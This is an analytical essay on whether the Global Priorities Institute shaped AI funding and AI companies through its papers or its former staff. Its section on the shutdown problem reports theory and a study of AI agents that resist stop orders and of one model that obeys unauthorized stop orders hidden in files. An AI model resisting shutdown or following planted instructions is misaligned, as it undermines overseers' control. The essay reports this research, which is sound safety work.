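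Four years earlier, GPI had seemed surer of what to measure. In *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world* (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris 2017), Hutchinson, who was helping to set up the institute, expected to judge it in the short to medium term mainly by its articles in top journals. She also mentioned good academic visitors, university courses on the institute's subject, and papers that other academics wrote in response to its work. If nobody was responding, she said, GPI would have to rethink its strategy. These all measure success in universities, and none would have shown whether a funder had changed its mind about AI.

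Hutchinson had a broader effect in mind, since academics advise journalists and policymakers and teach people who later become leaders. She compared GPI's task with that of the neoliberal economists, who had a poor reputation in the 1940s and 1950s but became dominant within a few decades, partly by developing their ideas in universities. Training people was part of the thinking from the start, but she described professors and their students, not grantmakers. The interview also invited listeners to donate to GPI, which gave her a reason to sound hopeful. She still agreed that it was risky to write papers that the right people might never read.

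In a comment below the plan for 2022, GPI author Philip Trammell wrote that his work on when philanthropists should spend their money had motivated Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, to start its Patient Philanthropy Fund. He added that a few larger philanthropists had told him his work had at least some effect on how they spread their giving over time. One of his papers models funders who support the same cause but differ in how much they care about the future. It finds that the patient ones will often invest everything for a long time before spending any of it.

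This is the author's own account, so a statement from Founders Pledge would be better evidence. But he named a particular fund in public, where its staff could have corrected him, and the action follows closely from the argument. This example has little to do with AI priorities, though. A fund that saves money for later has less to spend on AI now, even if it spends some on AI eventually.

Trammell also warned against judging research only by cases as clear as this one. He wrote that most philosophers have almost no effect on the world, but a few, such as Locke and Marx, have had a huge effect, much of it indirect and some of it long after they died. If GPI's papers have this kind of influence, a search made a year or so after the institute closed will miss most of it.

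By the time Eva Vivalt resigned as director, she expected GPI to have most of its impact through researchers elsewhere. She described economics and psychology at GPI as "stubs" and said most of the work GPI supported took place outside it. GPI helped more with ideas, discussion and meetings than with money. Vivalt argued that this arrangement suited academic life, because professors are scattered across universities and even postdocs eventually become professors somewhere. She saw the amount of research now taking place elsewhere as a sign that the field had matured.

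She also explained why GPI had not run its summer fellowship that year. She said the programme took up a huge amount of researchers' time, and that a handful of outstanding participants had brought far greater benefits than typical participants, so GPI could run it less often, choose fellows more strictly and keep most of the benefit. If she was right, averages are a poor guide to GPI's influence, because two or three former fellows could matter more than all the others combined. But she named no fellows and did not explain how she judged the benefits. By benefits, she may well have meant good academic research rather than influence over funding or AI companies.

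In its farewell review of its seven years, the Global Priorities Institute listed its publications, 20 academic workshops and the universities where it had placed its predoctoral fellows. It did not claim to have influenced any funder or AI company. This is mild evidence that its staff did not see such influence as their main achievement, since people usually mention their successes in a farewell. But a university institute might also prefer to leave out achievements that other academics would not admire.

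### What Open Philanthropy said it was paying for

Open Philanthropy gave research as its main reason for funding GPI. It announced each grant from 2018 to 2022 with nearly the same sentence, which described GPI as a centre for foundational research to inform people and institutions trying to do as much good as possible. For both 2023 grants, it shortened this to foundational research on cause prioritization.

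Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its earlier grants treat hiring people as a way to do that research. It said it made the 2018 grant, which partly paid for new fellows, because of its interest in supporting effective altruism. In 2020, it expected GPI to hire more early-career fellows in philosophy or economics. Neither description suggests that the fellows should go on to work for funders or AI companies.

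Open Philanthropy came closest to citing people as the reason for a grant with its 2021 grant, which it placed under its work on growing the community of people researching humanity's long-run future. A larger community would give funders and AI groups more people to hire, but the stated aim was more researchers.

From 2022, when its grants to GPI came under global catastrophic risks, Open Philanthropy no longer mentioned hiring or training. It listed research as the only purpose of that year's grant. It gave the February 2023 money for operational costs and described the October grants in almost the same words.

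Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its grants to GPI are a paragraph or two long, and GPI's staff reviewed at least the first three before publication. Neither organization had much reason to mention private hopes, such as finding future employees. A committee combined its members' judgments to set the size of the 2020 grant, and those members may have had different reasons for liking GPI. The descriptions are therefore good evidence of what Open Philanthropy was willing to say publicly, but a less reliable guide to everything it wanted.

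### Contact before anyone changed jobs

In the 2017 interview with Wiblin and colleagues, before GPI had officially opened, Hutchinson said that someone from Open Philanthropy, whom she did not name, sat on its board. She said this let GPI ask what work would be useful to the funder and whether it came in a useful form. By June 2022, GPI's board of advisors included Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy and Habiba Islam, an adviser at the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

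GPI and Open Philanthropy could exchange ideas for years before Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Benjamin Tereick left GPI for the funder. This makes any agreement between the two organizations harder to interpret. If a GPI paper matched Open Philanthropy's views, Open Philanthropy might have adopted those views after reading the paper, or it might have suggested the topic.

Long-run forecasting is a possible example of influence. GPI made it a priority for 2022, and Open Philanthropy's staff had long been interested in forecasts. But GPI said it chose the subject because better forecasts could help answer the objection that people know too little about the far future to improve it. There is no public evidence that the board proposed the subject, and it is unclear how often the advisers met or whether GPI followed their advice.

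The tie to 80,000 Hours worked differently, because that charity influences where people apply for jobs. Its 2017 podcast with Hutchinson advertised two research posts at GPI and offered coaching to listeners who wanted to do global priorities research. GPI's ideas could also reach the charity's advisers through Islam. For some people who read GPI's work and later took jobs in AI, the same adviser may have suggested both the reading and the job.

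### Four papers and their authors

A better test of the papers' influence is whether funders and AI companies used them. Four are especially relevant to AI, and the Global Priorities Institute included all four in its final list of publications. Their authors had very different ties to the institute.

| Paper | Authors with a GPI tie | Other authors | Author known to have joined a funder or AI company |
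|---|---|---|---|
| "Economic Growth under Transformative AI" | Trammell | Anton Korinek | Korinek, at Anthropic |
| "Existential Risk and Growth" | Aschenbrenner, Trammell | None | Aschenbrenner, at the FTX Future Fund and then OpenAI |
| "The Shutdown Problem" | Thornley | None | None |
| "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" | Butlin | Nine, including Kyle Fish | Fish, at Anthropic |

A citation may reflect a lot of influence or almost none, depending on how the authors used the paper and whether they needed it. Some authors build their argument on an earlier paper and would have written something different without it. Others cite one to show that they know the field, or to support a decision they have already made.

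### The growth papers

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed what economic theory predicts if AI can do nearly all work. Normally, adding machines to a fixed number of workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If machines can do all the work, including making more machines, that limit disappears. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, K, so that

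Y = bK.

If people invest a share s of output and machines wear out at rate d, the economy grows at rate sb − d. With b = 0.5, s = 0.3 and d = 0.05, for example, it grows by 10% a year as long as those numbers hold. Almost all the income goes to the owners of machines.

Trammell and Korinek found that full automation of production reliably raises growth and lowers workers' share of income across the models they reviewed. Automating research as well would speed up these changes, but automating research alone might not cause them. Wages could rise or fall, because workers would get a much smaller share of a much larger total.

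Anthropic's researchers have used this work. In September 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which models what AI might do to the American economy by 2030. They write that the model builds on the framework of Trammell and Korinek, among other work. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the mildest, GDP in 2030 is only 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI.

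In the model from Anthropic's group, as in the earlier paper, growth rises and labour's share falls. But its production equations follow an older tradition in economics, which treats the economy as a set of tasks and has machines gradually take over more of them. The group also concentrates on the next few years, when physical work still slows research down, and finds that automated research adds little to growth by 2030. The citation seems to reflect some influence, though the group could probably have built a similar model without Trammell's work.

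Korinek is the first author of the Anthropic paper, so he was citing himself, and he would have brought his ideas to the company even without the citation. He had also advised Anthropic before he worked there. According to UVA Darden (2025), his business school at the University of Virginia, he joined a new council in June 2025 to help assess AI's economic effects, and hoped to inform decision-makers at Anthropic about how their technology would affect the economy. In 2026, Anthropic announced that he was joining its economic research team, on leave from the university, to lead a study of how very capable AI could reshape economic activity.

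GPI can claim only part of the credit for those ideas. Its final list marks Trammell as an affiliate but shows no tie to Korinek, who had already written about AI, income and unemployment with the economist Joseph Stiglitz in 2019. The Centre for the Governance of AI also presents the paper as its research, on a page called *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*. Still, the case fits Vivalt's expectation that GPI would have its impact through outsiders, because Korinek, whom GPI never employed, wrote with Trammell and then took their shared work into an AI company.

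Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and former GPI affiliate, is the second author on the Anthropic paper. It is unclear whether he works for Anthropic or contributed from Stanford, but he has at least collaborated closely with the company's staff. Jones was an established expert on economic growth long before GPI existed, and the Anthropic model uses an approach to innovation that he published in 1995. He is very unlikely to have learned that approach from GPI, though GPI may have encouraged his interest in AI.

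The paper's effect on Anthropic's decisions is also unclear. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios and say the paper's views are not necessarily Anthropic's. The company could use the paper's model to advise governments or plan its own research, but a working paper does not commit it to anything.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI, cites Trammell and Korinek's paper, though neither of them is known to work at the company. The paper is one of hundreds of references, so the citation shows that someone writing the plan knew the paper, but not that it changed the plan. The plan also cites at least three reports that Tom Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy and a paper that MacAskill wrote with a colleague at Forethought. On AI and economic growth, Open Philanthropy's own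 research seems to have been at least as visible to the company as GPI's.

"Existential Risk and Growth", in which Aschenbrenner and Trammell argue that faster progress can be safer in the long run, was still a working paper when GPI closed. Korinek and colleagues do not cite it, but they deliberately leave catastrophic risks out of their model. They also do not cite a paper on growth and existential risk by Jones, one of their co-authors, so a missing citation does not mean they were unaware of the subject.

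This evidence does not include a search of other companies' or funders' documents, some of which may cite "Existential Risk and Growth". Aschenbrenner was at OpenAI for about a year and could have explained the paper's argument to colleagues there without leaving a written record. If he did, it would again be hard to separate the paper's influence from his own.

### The shutdown problem

Elliott Thornley's "The Shutdown Problem" (2024) has had a clearer effect on other researchers than on any company. An AI agent that prefers to keep running has a reason to resist shutdown, and one that prefers what happens after a shutdown has a reason to get its shutdown button pressed, even if it has to give something up. An agent with neither reason would have to be exactly indifferent between the two outcomes, and a slight change in what it expects from either could end that indifference. Thornley proved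 three theorems that make this problem precise.

At least one legal paper, *The Law of Stop* (2026), cites those theorems. It concerns legal orders to stop AI agents, and it uses the theorems to support the point that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when doing so hinders their other goals. Law has little overlap with the philosophy of decision-making, so the argument probably reached the field through Thornley's paper rather than through anyone who knew him. A paper could have roughly this kind of influence without its author's involvement, though lawyers do not decide what AI companies build.

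Other researchers have changed his formulation or criticized his solution. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) treats his version as a leading one but allows the right behaviour to depend on the circumstances, replaces the button with any request to shut down, and drops the rule that an agent must never cause such a request. For example, an agent about to do something catastrophic perhaps ought to encourage people to switch it off.

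*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects to his later proposal that an agent should compare outcomes only when it runs for the same length of time in each. Such an agent might have a one-in-a-million chance of staying on after an order to shut down. When it compares the longer runs, it plans as though it will stay on, so it may prepare for a future that will almost certainly never happen and do its ordinary work less well. The paper also argues that the proposal does not guarantee that the agent will accept correction. People seldom criticize a paper in such detail when they cite it only for show, so the citation probably reflects real engagement with his work.

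After moving to the National University of Singapore, Thornley also worked on a method for testing current AI systems, described in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took records of AI agents doing computer tasks, inserted an order to stop and observed how a model responded. They tested seven models on 150 tasks, with six versions of the order at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the order was genuine.

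Most models nearly always stopped. Across the three sets of tasks, between 0.8% and 3.6% of responses did not comply, but the weakest model, Qwen 3.8 27B, failed to comply in 11.7% of trials on one set. Models often did much worse when they had no way to check the order. The noncompliance rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23% on the same set. Some models also stopped when they should not have. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 unauthorized orders that the researchers had hidden in files.

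This study cites Thornley's theory as one of several reasons to expect that capable agents may resist shutdown, alongside work going back to 2008. The experiment could have gone ahead without the theory. The results do little to confirm or refute his theorems, which concern agents that give something up to control the shutdown button. Many of the disobedient models treated the order as possibly fake or put finishing the task first. Thornley probably contributed more to the study himself than his 2024 paper did.

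Biyani and colleagues suggest that developers could use such tests before releasing a model, but it is unclear whether any company has done so. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan cites the 2015 paper that introduced the idea of corrigibility, but not "The Shutdown Problem". This is only one company's reference list, and nobody checked funders' calls for proposals for Thornley's work. On present evidence, Thornley has influenced the academic study of shutdown, but it is not known whether companies have noticed his work.

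### A paper and a new employee at Anthropic

"Taking AI Welfare Seriously" (2024) is the best example of a paper and one of its authors both exerting influence. Its ten authors argued that some AI systems might soon be conscious or have enough agency to matter morally, and that companies should start to prepare. Kyle Fish, one of the ten, joined Anthropic in mid-September 2024, after working on the report. Transformer reported in *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher* that his job was to investigate the welfare of AI models and what companies should do about it. 80,000 Hours later described him as the first full-time employee at any major AI company to focus on AI welfare.

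News of his job came out on the same day as the report. In April 2025, Anthropic announced a research programme on what it called model welfare. Its announcement, *Exploring model welfare* (2025), mentioned the report without giving its title and noted that David Chalmers, a leading philosopher of mind, was one of its authors. The programme would study how to decide whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, the importance of their preferences and signs of distress, and possible inexpensive ways to protect the systems. Anthropic said it was deeply uncertain about many of these questions.

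Anthropic wrote that it had supported an early project on which the report was based, so it had paid for some of the groundwork before the report existed. It also hired Fish, one of the report's authors, before publication. When it cited the report, it had already started the programme and wanted to show that others took the subject seriously too, so the citation could easily have been for show. The earlier support and the hiring of Fish are much better evidence that this line of research mattered to the company.

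The report and Fish probably played different roles at Anthropic. The report gave the company a public argument backed by well-known philosophers, which would have made an unusual programme easier to justify. Fish could turn that argument into experiments and proposals inside the company, where his co-authors had no authority. Anthropic might not have acted on the report without an employee to do this.

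GPI was responsible for very little of this, however. Transformer's *It’s time to take AI welfare seriously* describes the report as a joint project of Eleos AI and a centre at New York University. GPI's known connection is Butlin, who was already working on AI consciousness when he arrived. Fish has no known tie to the institute. GPI helped by employing Butlin while he worked on the subject, but Anthropic had other sources for the idea and hired someone else to pursue it.

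## Timing and comparison: whether the moves caused the influence

Several people from GPI now have a say over AI grants or AI research, but they might have got there without it. There are three plausible explanations:

- Training: GPI changed what they believed or what they could do.
- Selection: they were already heading for such work, and GPI only vouched for them and introduced them to employers.
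- Demand: AI organizations were growing so fast that they hired capable people from everywhere, including GPI.

| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training | People become interested in AI at GPI or later | They make different choices from colleagues in the same job |
| Selection | People are interested in AI before they reach GPI | They choose much as their colleagues do |
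| Demand | Moves cluster in years when AI budgets grow | Employers hire from many backgrounds at once |

All three explanations can be true of one person. Benjamin Tereick was interested in combining forecasts before he came to GPI, studied catastrophes there, and left for a funder that was about to expand its forecasting grants. A move is useful evidence only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the others. Adam Bales's move to Google DeepMind doesn't help much, because a few moves like it are likely under all three.

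A research post at Oxford could still determine who gets a job, because it shows employers that a demanding committee has already picked the candidate. But this affects AI priorities only if the person hired does the job differently from whoever would otherwise have had it.

Bales and Lucius Caviola seem to have turned to AI while at GPI, but Elliott Thornley, Bradford Saad and Patrick Butlin were already working on it when they joined the research staff. A better test of GPI's influence than this timing would compare the researchers it hired with those it narrowly turned down, but no such comparison is public. The two groups probably had similar interests and abilities, so a large difference in their later careers would suggest that GPI had an effect, though it would not show whether the effect came from GPI's training or its reputation.

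### When Open Philanthropy made AI a priority

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) dates Open Philanthropy's decision to prioritize AI to March 2015, almost three years before GPI opened. Open Philanthropy was then a project within GiveWell, a charity that evaluates other charities. Staff had been discussing AI informally for several years, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). The field was tiny, and two of its main organizations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, each had a budget of about $1 million a year.

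In May 2016 Open Philanthropy went further and made AI a major priority for the year. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its leader, Holden Karnofsky, put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, at 10% or more within 20 years. He thought the stakes were high enough to justify the priority even if the chance was only 10%. His main doubt had been whether anyone could do useful work so early, but conversations about open technical problems persuaded him that they could. His staff had spoken to 25 AI researchers by the time he wrote.

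The funder was already acting on the kind of reasoning that multiplies a modest probability by enormous stakes before GPI's philosophers studied it. They could still refine or criticize that reasoning.

In describing his organization's contacts, Karnofsky also mentioned the effective altruism community, Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence at the Future of Humanity Institute, and his colleague Daniel Dewey, who had worked there. He worried that he and his staff were in an "echo chamber" with their closest advisers. Oxford researchers therefore probably helped turn the funder towards AI, but they were at the Future of Humanity Institute, not GPI. William MacAskill and other future members of GPI belonged to the effective altruism community and may have influenced Open Philanthropy too, but anything they did before GPI existed can't be credited to it.

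### AI spending before and after the hires

The early decision does not settle whether GPI affected how much the funder later spent or what it spent the money on. The table lists the available figures alongside the work that people from GPI's staff lists were doing at the funder. The first figure comes from Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, the second from Berger's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024), and the rest from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

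| Period | Funding | People from GPI's lists at the funder |
|---|---|---|
| Up to March 2019 | Over $110 million for AI in total | None known |
| 2019 to 2022 | Yearly grants for all catastrophic risks rose more than sevenfold | Emily Oehlsen from 2021, then Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, mainly on global health |
| 2024 | $168 million for AI | The same two, plus Tereick on forecasting |
| 2025 | $351 million for AI | Oehlsen took charge of AI and biosecurity |
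| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected for AI | O'Keeffe-O'Donovan also now on AI |

These figures don't form a single series. The first includes $55 million for one new research centre at Georgetown University, and the second covers biosecurity as well as AI. The last three cover technical safety, security and field-building, so they are higher than the totals for technical safety alone. Longterm Wiki repeats an estimate of $46 million for AI safety in 2023, but this may cover fewer kinds of grant, so that comparing it with the 2024 figure could exaggerate the growth.

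The sevenfold rise came before anyone on GPI's lists seems to have worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, so these hires can't explain it. GPI's papers might have contributed, since Hilary Greaves and MacAskill's argument for longtermism was circulating by 2019. But Berger gave other reasons for Open Philanthropy's next expansion. In 2023, Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" because it thought AI and biological risks were not only long-term problems. If this reflected a change of view and not just of presentation, Open Philanthropy was relying less on GPI's central argument just as it planned to spend more.

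One of Berger's reasons was the collapse of the FTX Future Fund in late 2022. Open Philanthropy had expected that fund to give tens of billions of dollars, so the collapse more than halved the money it expected to be available for catastrophic risks. Its staff usually assume that the good done by total funding F grows with the logarithm of F, as

k ln F,

where k is a constant. An extra dollar then does k/F of good, so halving F doubles the value of the next dollar. Partly for this reason, Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough grants. Berger also wrote that rapid progress had led him to expect more from AI. A bankruptcy and better AI models changed the plan, and he mentioned no academic argument.

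The growth since early 2025 is harder to dismiss as evidence of influence, because Oehlsen, a former GPI scholar, took over the work at about that time. AI commitments doubled that year. In August 2026 alone they came to $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. She appears to have written the post on scaling up, which describes changes that the person in charge could make. For example, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. It is reasonable to think she affected how quickly the money went out.

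But the post gives reasons that have little to do with GPI. Its author had come to expect very capable AI sooner because of recent progress, the spread of coding agents, AI companies' revenue and her own daily use of AI. She also expected many new donors and wanted charities to be ready for them. Coefficient Giving was also expanding its work on global health and farm animals that year, which suggests that one person's interest in AI was not the only cause of the growth.

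Other funders, including Longview Philanthropy, were also growing or planning to give large sums. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that for 2026 Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million. The demand explanation fits this pattern well, as well as O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's late move to AI, which came when the AI budget was growing fast.

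### Whether people from GPI choose differently

Most of the people who built the funder's AI work cannot have learned their priorities at GPI. Berger wrote that until January 2024 the funder's four most senior programme leaders for catastrophic risks had all been there a long time, three of them for at least eight years. Those three therefore joined by about 2016, before GPI opened.

More recent grantmakers arrived by many routes, and several, including Peter Favaloro and Jake Mendel, have no known tie to GPI. Ben Stewart, who investigates AI grants at Longview, previously earned a medical degree, did freelance research for the Future of Humanity Institute and held a fellowship at Open Philanthropy, according to Longview's page *Ben Stewart*.

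*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a spring 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving apparently written by Luke Muehlhauser, names four members of his team whom he hired straight from university or during or just after graduate school. He wrote that all four had moved large sums of money within 18 months. A commenter said that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. If so, an elite university may have been a more useful credential than a particular institute within it.

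If the training explanation is right, people from GPI should also fund different things. Public records are only a weak test of this because they seldom show who chose a grant. When Coefficient Giving names the staff responsible, they are not on GPI's lists. Mendel and Matt MacDermott recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Catherine Brewer and Muehlhauser recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, partly for new work on the economics of AI.

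The Epoch AI grant is close to GPI's interests, and Philip Trammell works at Epoch AI. Muehlhauser sat on GPI's board of advisors, so he could have picked up an interest in the subject from GPI. But he had been making AI grants for years and had many other reasons to value Epoch AI's data. The funder's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new organization called Resolution, went to research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. GPI had published little on alignment apart from Thornley's work.

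Tereick's forecasting grants are the best sign that a former GPI researcher took grantmaking in a distinct direction, since some of them supported work on questions like those he had studied at GPI. But Muehlhauser's team had funded forecasting before Tereick arrived. Zach Freitas-Groff's grants at Longview for work on digital minds also stand out, but he came through the Forethought Foundation, not GPI. There is nothing yet to compare for O'Keeffe-O'Donovan.

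### If the next candidate had taken the job

A grantmaker who handles $30 million a year makes less than $30 million worth of difference, because someone else might have made similar grants if they had turned the job down. How much less depends on who that would have been, and on whether anyone would have filled the job.

Coefficient Giving argues in its recruitment post that when a strong candidate declines a grantmaking job, the usual result is one fewer grantmaker, and the money is held for another year. The funder regularly hires fewer people than it planned. It estimates that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

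Even then, most of the money is delayed and not lost. Let M be the money one grantmaker would handle and p the chance that the job would otherwise have stayed empty. Suppose that waiting a year wastes a share w of the money's value, and that a replacement would have chosen grants worse by a share d. Hiring the first-choice candidate is then worth

M × [p × w + (1 − p) × d].

If M is $30 million, p is 50%, w is 20% and d is 10%, the result is $4.5 million. These percentages are invented, but any sensible choice gives a figure well below $30 million. If AI is about to change the world very quickly, w and the value of each hire could both be much higher.

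A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that money had to wait. He named five organizations he thought could each use another $10 million, and said his fund's temporary grantmakers can assess such groups in a month or two. The post's author replied that some groups want to rely less on one funder, some could use more money but not well enough to meet the funder's standard, and others are waiting for a review that nobody has time to do. He also expected new staff to spend much of their time finding founders for organizations that don't yet exist, which takes longer than answering applications. Both could be right about different grants. The post was a job advertisement, so its author had a reason to stress how much each hire matters.

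If good candidates are scarce, GPI could have affected AI funding by bringing more of them to the funder's attention, even if it only selected people and changed nobody's mind. But without GPI, someone who spent two years there as a postdoc might have started making grants two years earlier, or been more likely to leave academia. At least half of the 25 salaried researchers on GPI's lists went on to university posts or stayed in them.

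The shortage described in 2026 may also have been less severe when people left GPI. Open Philanthropy hired O'Keeffe-O'Donovan in 2022 for global health, where there may have been more candidates. In catastrophic risks, the shortage began before 2026. Berger admitted in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly in that area, only doubling its programme staff while grants rose sevenfold, and noted that there were few experienced professionals to recruit.

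### What studies of scientists' job moves suggest

Researchers have studied whether knowledge spreads through publications or through people who change jobs. In *The economic effects of basic research*, Zellner (2003) looked at scientists who left the Max Planck Society, a German network of research institutes, for industry. He treated their moves as a way for companies to gain knowledge that scientists carry with them. In *Evaluating the social economic benefits of publicly funded basic research*, Zellner (2002) argued that studies of basic research pay too much attention to its findings and too little to general methods of solving problems, which are also useful outside science. He concluded that assessments of the social value of basic research should follow scientists' careers.

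Witt and Zellner (2005), in *Knowledge-based Entrepreneurship*, explain why companies need to hire scientists. Any company with trained staff can use a published finding without meeting the scientists behind it. But skills such as running an experiment or handling an instrument are hard to write down, so a company has to hire someone who has practised them. These skills also go out of date quickly once a scientist leaves research, so companies have to keep hiring.

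By this reasoning, GPI's people could have mattered more than its papers, but the case is weaker in philosophy than in laboratory science. Philosophers have no instruments, and a good paper sets out nearly the whole argument. A grantmaker who reads Thorstad's calculation about extinction risk has most of what Thorstad could offer in person. Beyond the paper, a researcher mainly offers skill in turning a vague problem into one that people can work on. Witt and Zellner consider such analytical skills among the most important in research, but much less specific to one discipline. People could therefore have learned them in many places besides GPI. These skills probably last longer than laboratory techniques.

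A larger study, *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, 2012), followed leading medical scientists who moved between American universities and research institutes. Of the 9,483 scientists in its initial sample, 2,894 had moved at least 50 miles. The study paired articles that movers had published before moving with articles by scientists who had stayed. The articles in each of the 10,249 pairs came from the same journal and year and had similar citations up to the move. Because the articles were already in print, the move could not have changed their quality.

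After the move, each article gained about 0.07 more citations a year than its match from researchers near the author's new workplace. That is about one extra citation every 14 years, but few articles get many citations from any one place. By the end of the period, movers' old articles had more than twice as many citations near the new workplace as the matched articles had in a randomly chosen distant place. Citations near the old workplace did not fall measurably. Researchers who move therefore seem to spread their published ideas to new colleagues, while former colleagues keep using the papers.

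Citations between patents followed a different pattern. After a scientist left, each of their patents lost about 0.12 citations a year near the old workplace. Companies owned most of the citing patents, so they may depend more than academics on having the scientist nearby. But the decline seems to have begun almost four years before the move, and some scientists may have left because local companies were losing interest. If funders and AI companies resemble these firms, GPI's ideas would reach them better through personal contact with its researchers.

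There are good reasons not to apply the numbers to GPI. Azoulay and colleagues left out scientists who went into industry, the move most like a philosopher joining a funder. The scientists they studied were eminent, averaging more than 170 papers each, and most ran or worked in laboratories. Grantmakers seldom publish, so they could rely heavily on a GPI paper without ever citing it. Online access to papers doesn't seem to have removed the advantage of moving, though. The advantage was nearly four times as large for articles from 1995 onwards as for earlier ones, which surprised the researchers and may reflect other changes over time.

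*Matching or Clashing* (Dreier, Goethner and Lawson, 2025), a German study, supports the selection explanation more directly. It surveyed 469 scientists and found out where they were working about three and a half years later. The best predictor of a move into industry was already wanting to leave academia. Job offers made a difference to scientists who wanted to leave, but those who had an offer and didn't want to leave were the least likely of all to move. This suggests that Coefficient Giving could not simply have hired away philosophers who were content at GPI. However, the survey covered people who were already working as scientists, so it can't show whether their institutes had made them want to leave.

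### The case for papers

A paper can reach far more people than its author can. Thornley's shutdown theorems have reached legal scholars, for example, and Trammell's work with Anton Korinek has reached Google DeepMind. Someone who takes a job at a funder influences one organization, mostly while they remain there, whereas many people can read a paper at once, even after its author has changed jobs or the institute has closed.

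Papers could also explain some of the influence that seems to come from people. Azoulay and colleagues found that citations to a scientist's work from their future workplace were rising two years before the move. They took this as evidence that universities recruit leading scientists partly for their ideas. When an employer hires a philosopher after reading their work, the staff list shows the move but not the paper that led to it. Writing papers also teaches researchers to find the weak point in an argument, which is much of what a grantmaker or an AI researcher needs to do.

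When influence depends on both a paper and its author, there may be no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose the paper would have had 1 unit of influence without its author's help, the author would have had 1 unit without the paper, and together they have 6. Removing either one loses 5 units, so credit measured this way adds up to 10, although there are only 6 units to share. Giving each of them 3 would make the total correct, but that split is only a convention.

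Anthropic's work on model welfare may be an example of this, since the company had a report by well-known philosophers and employed one of its authors. Joseph Carlsmith's move to Anthropic may be another, though Open Philanthropy, not GPI, deserves most of the credit for his writing and experience.
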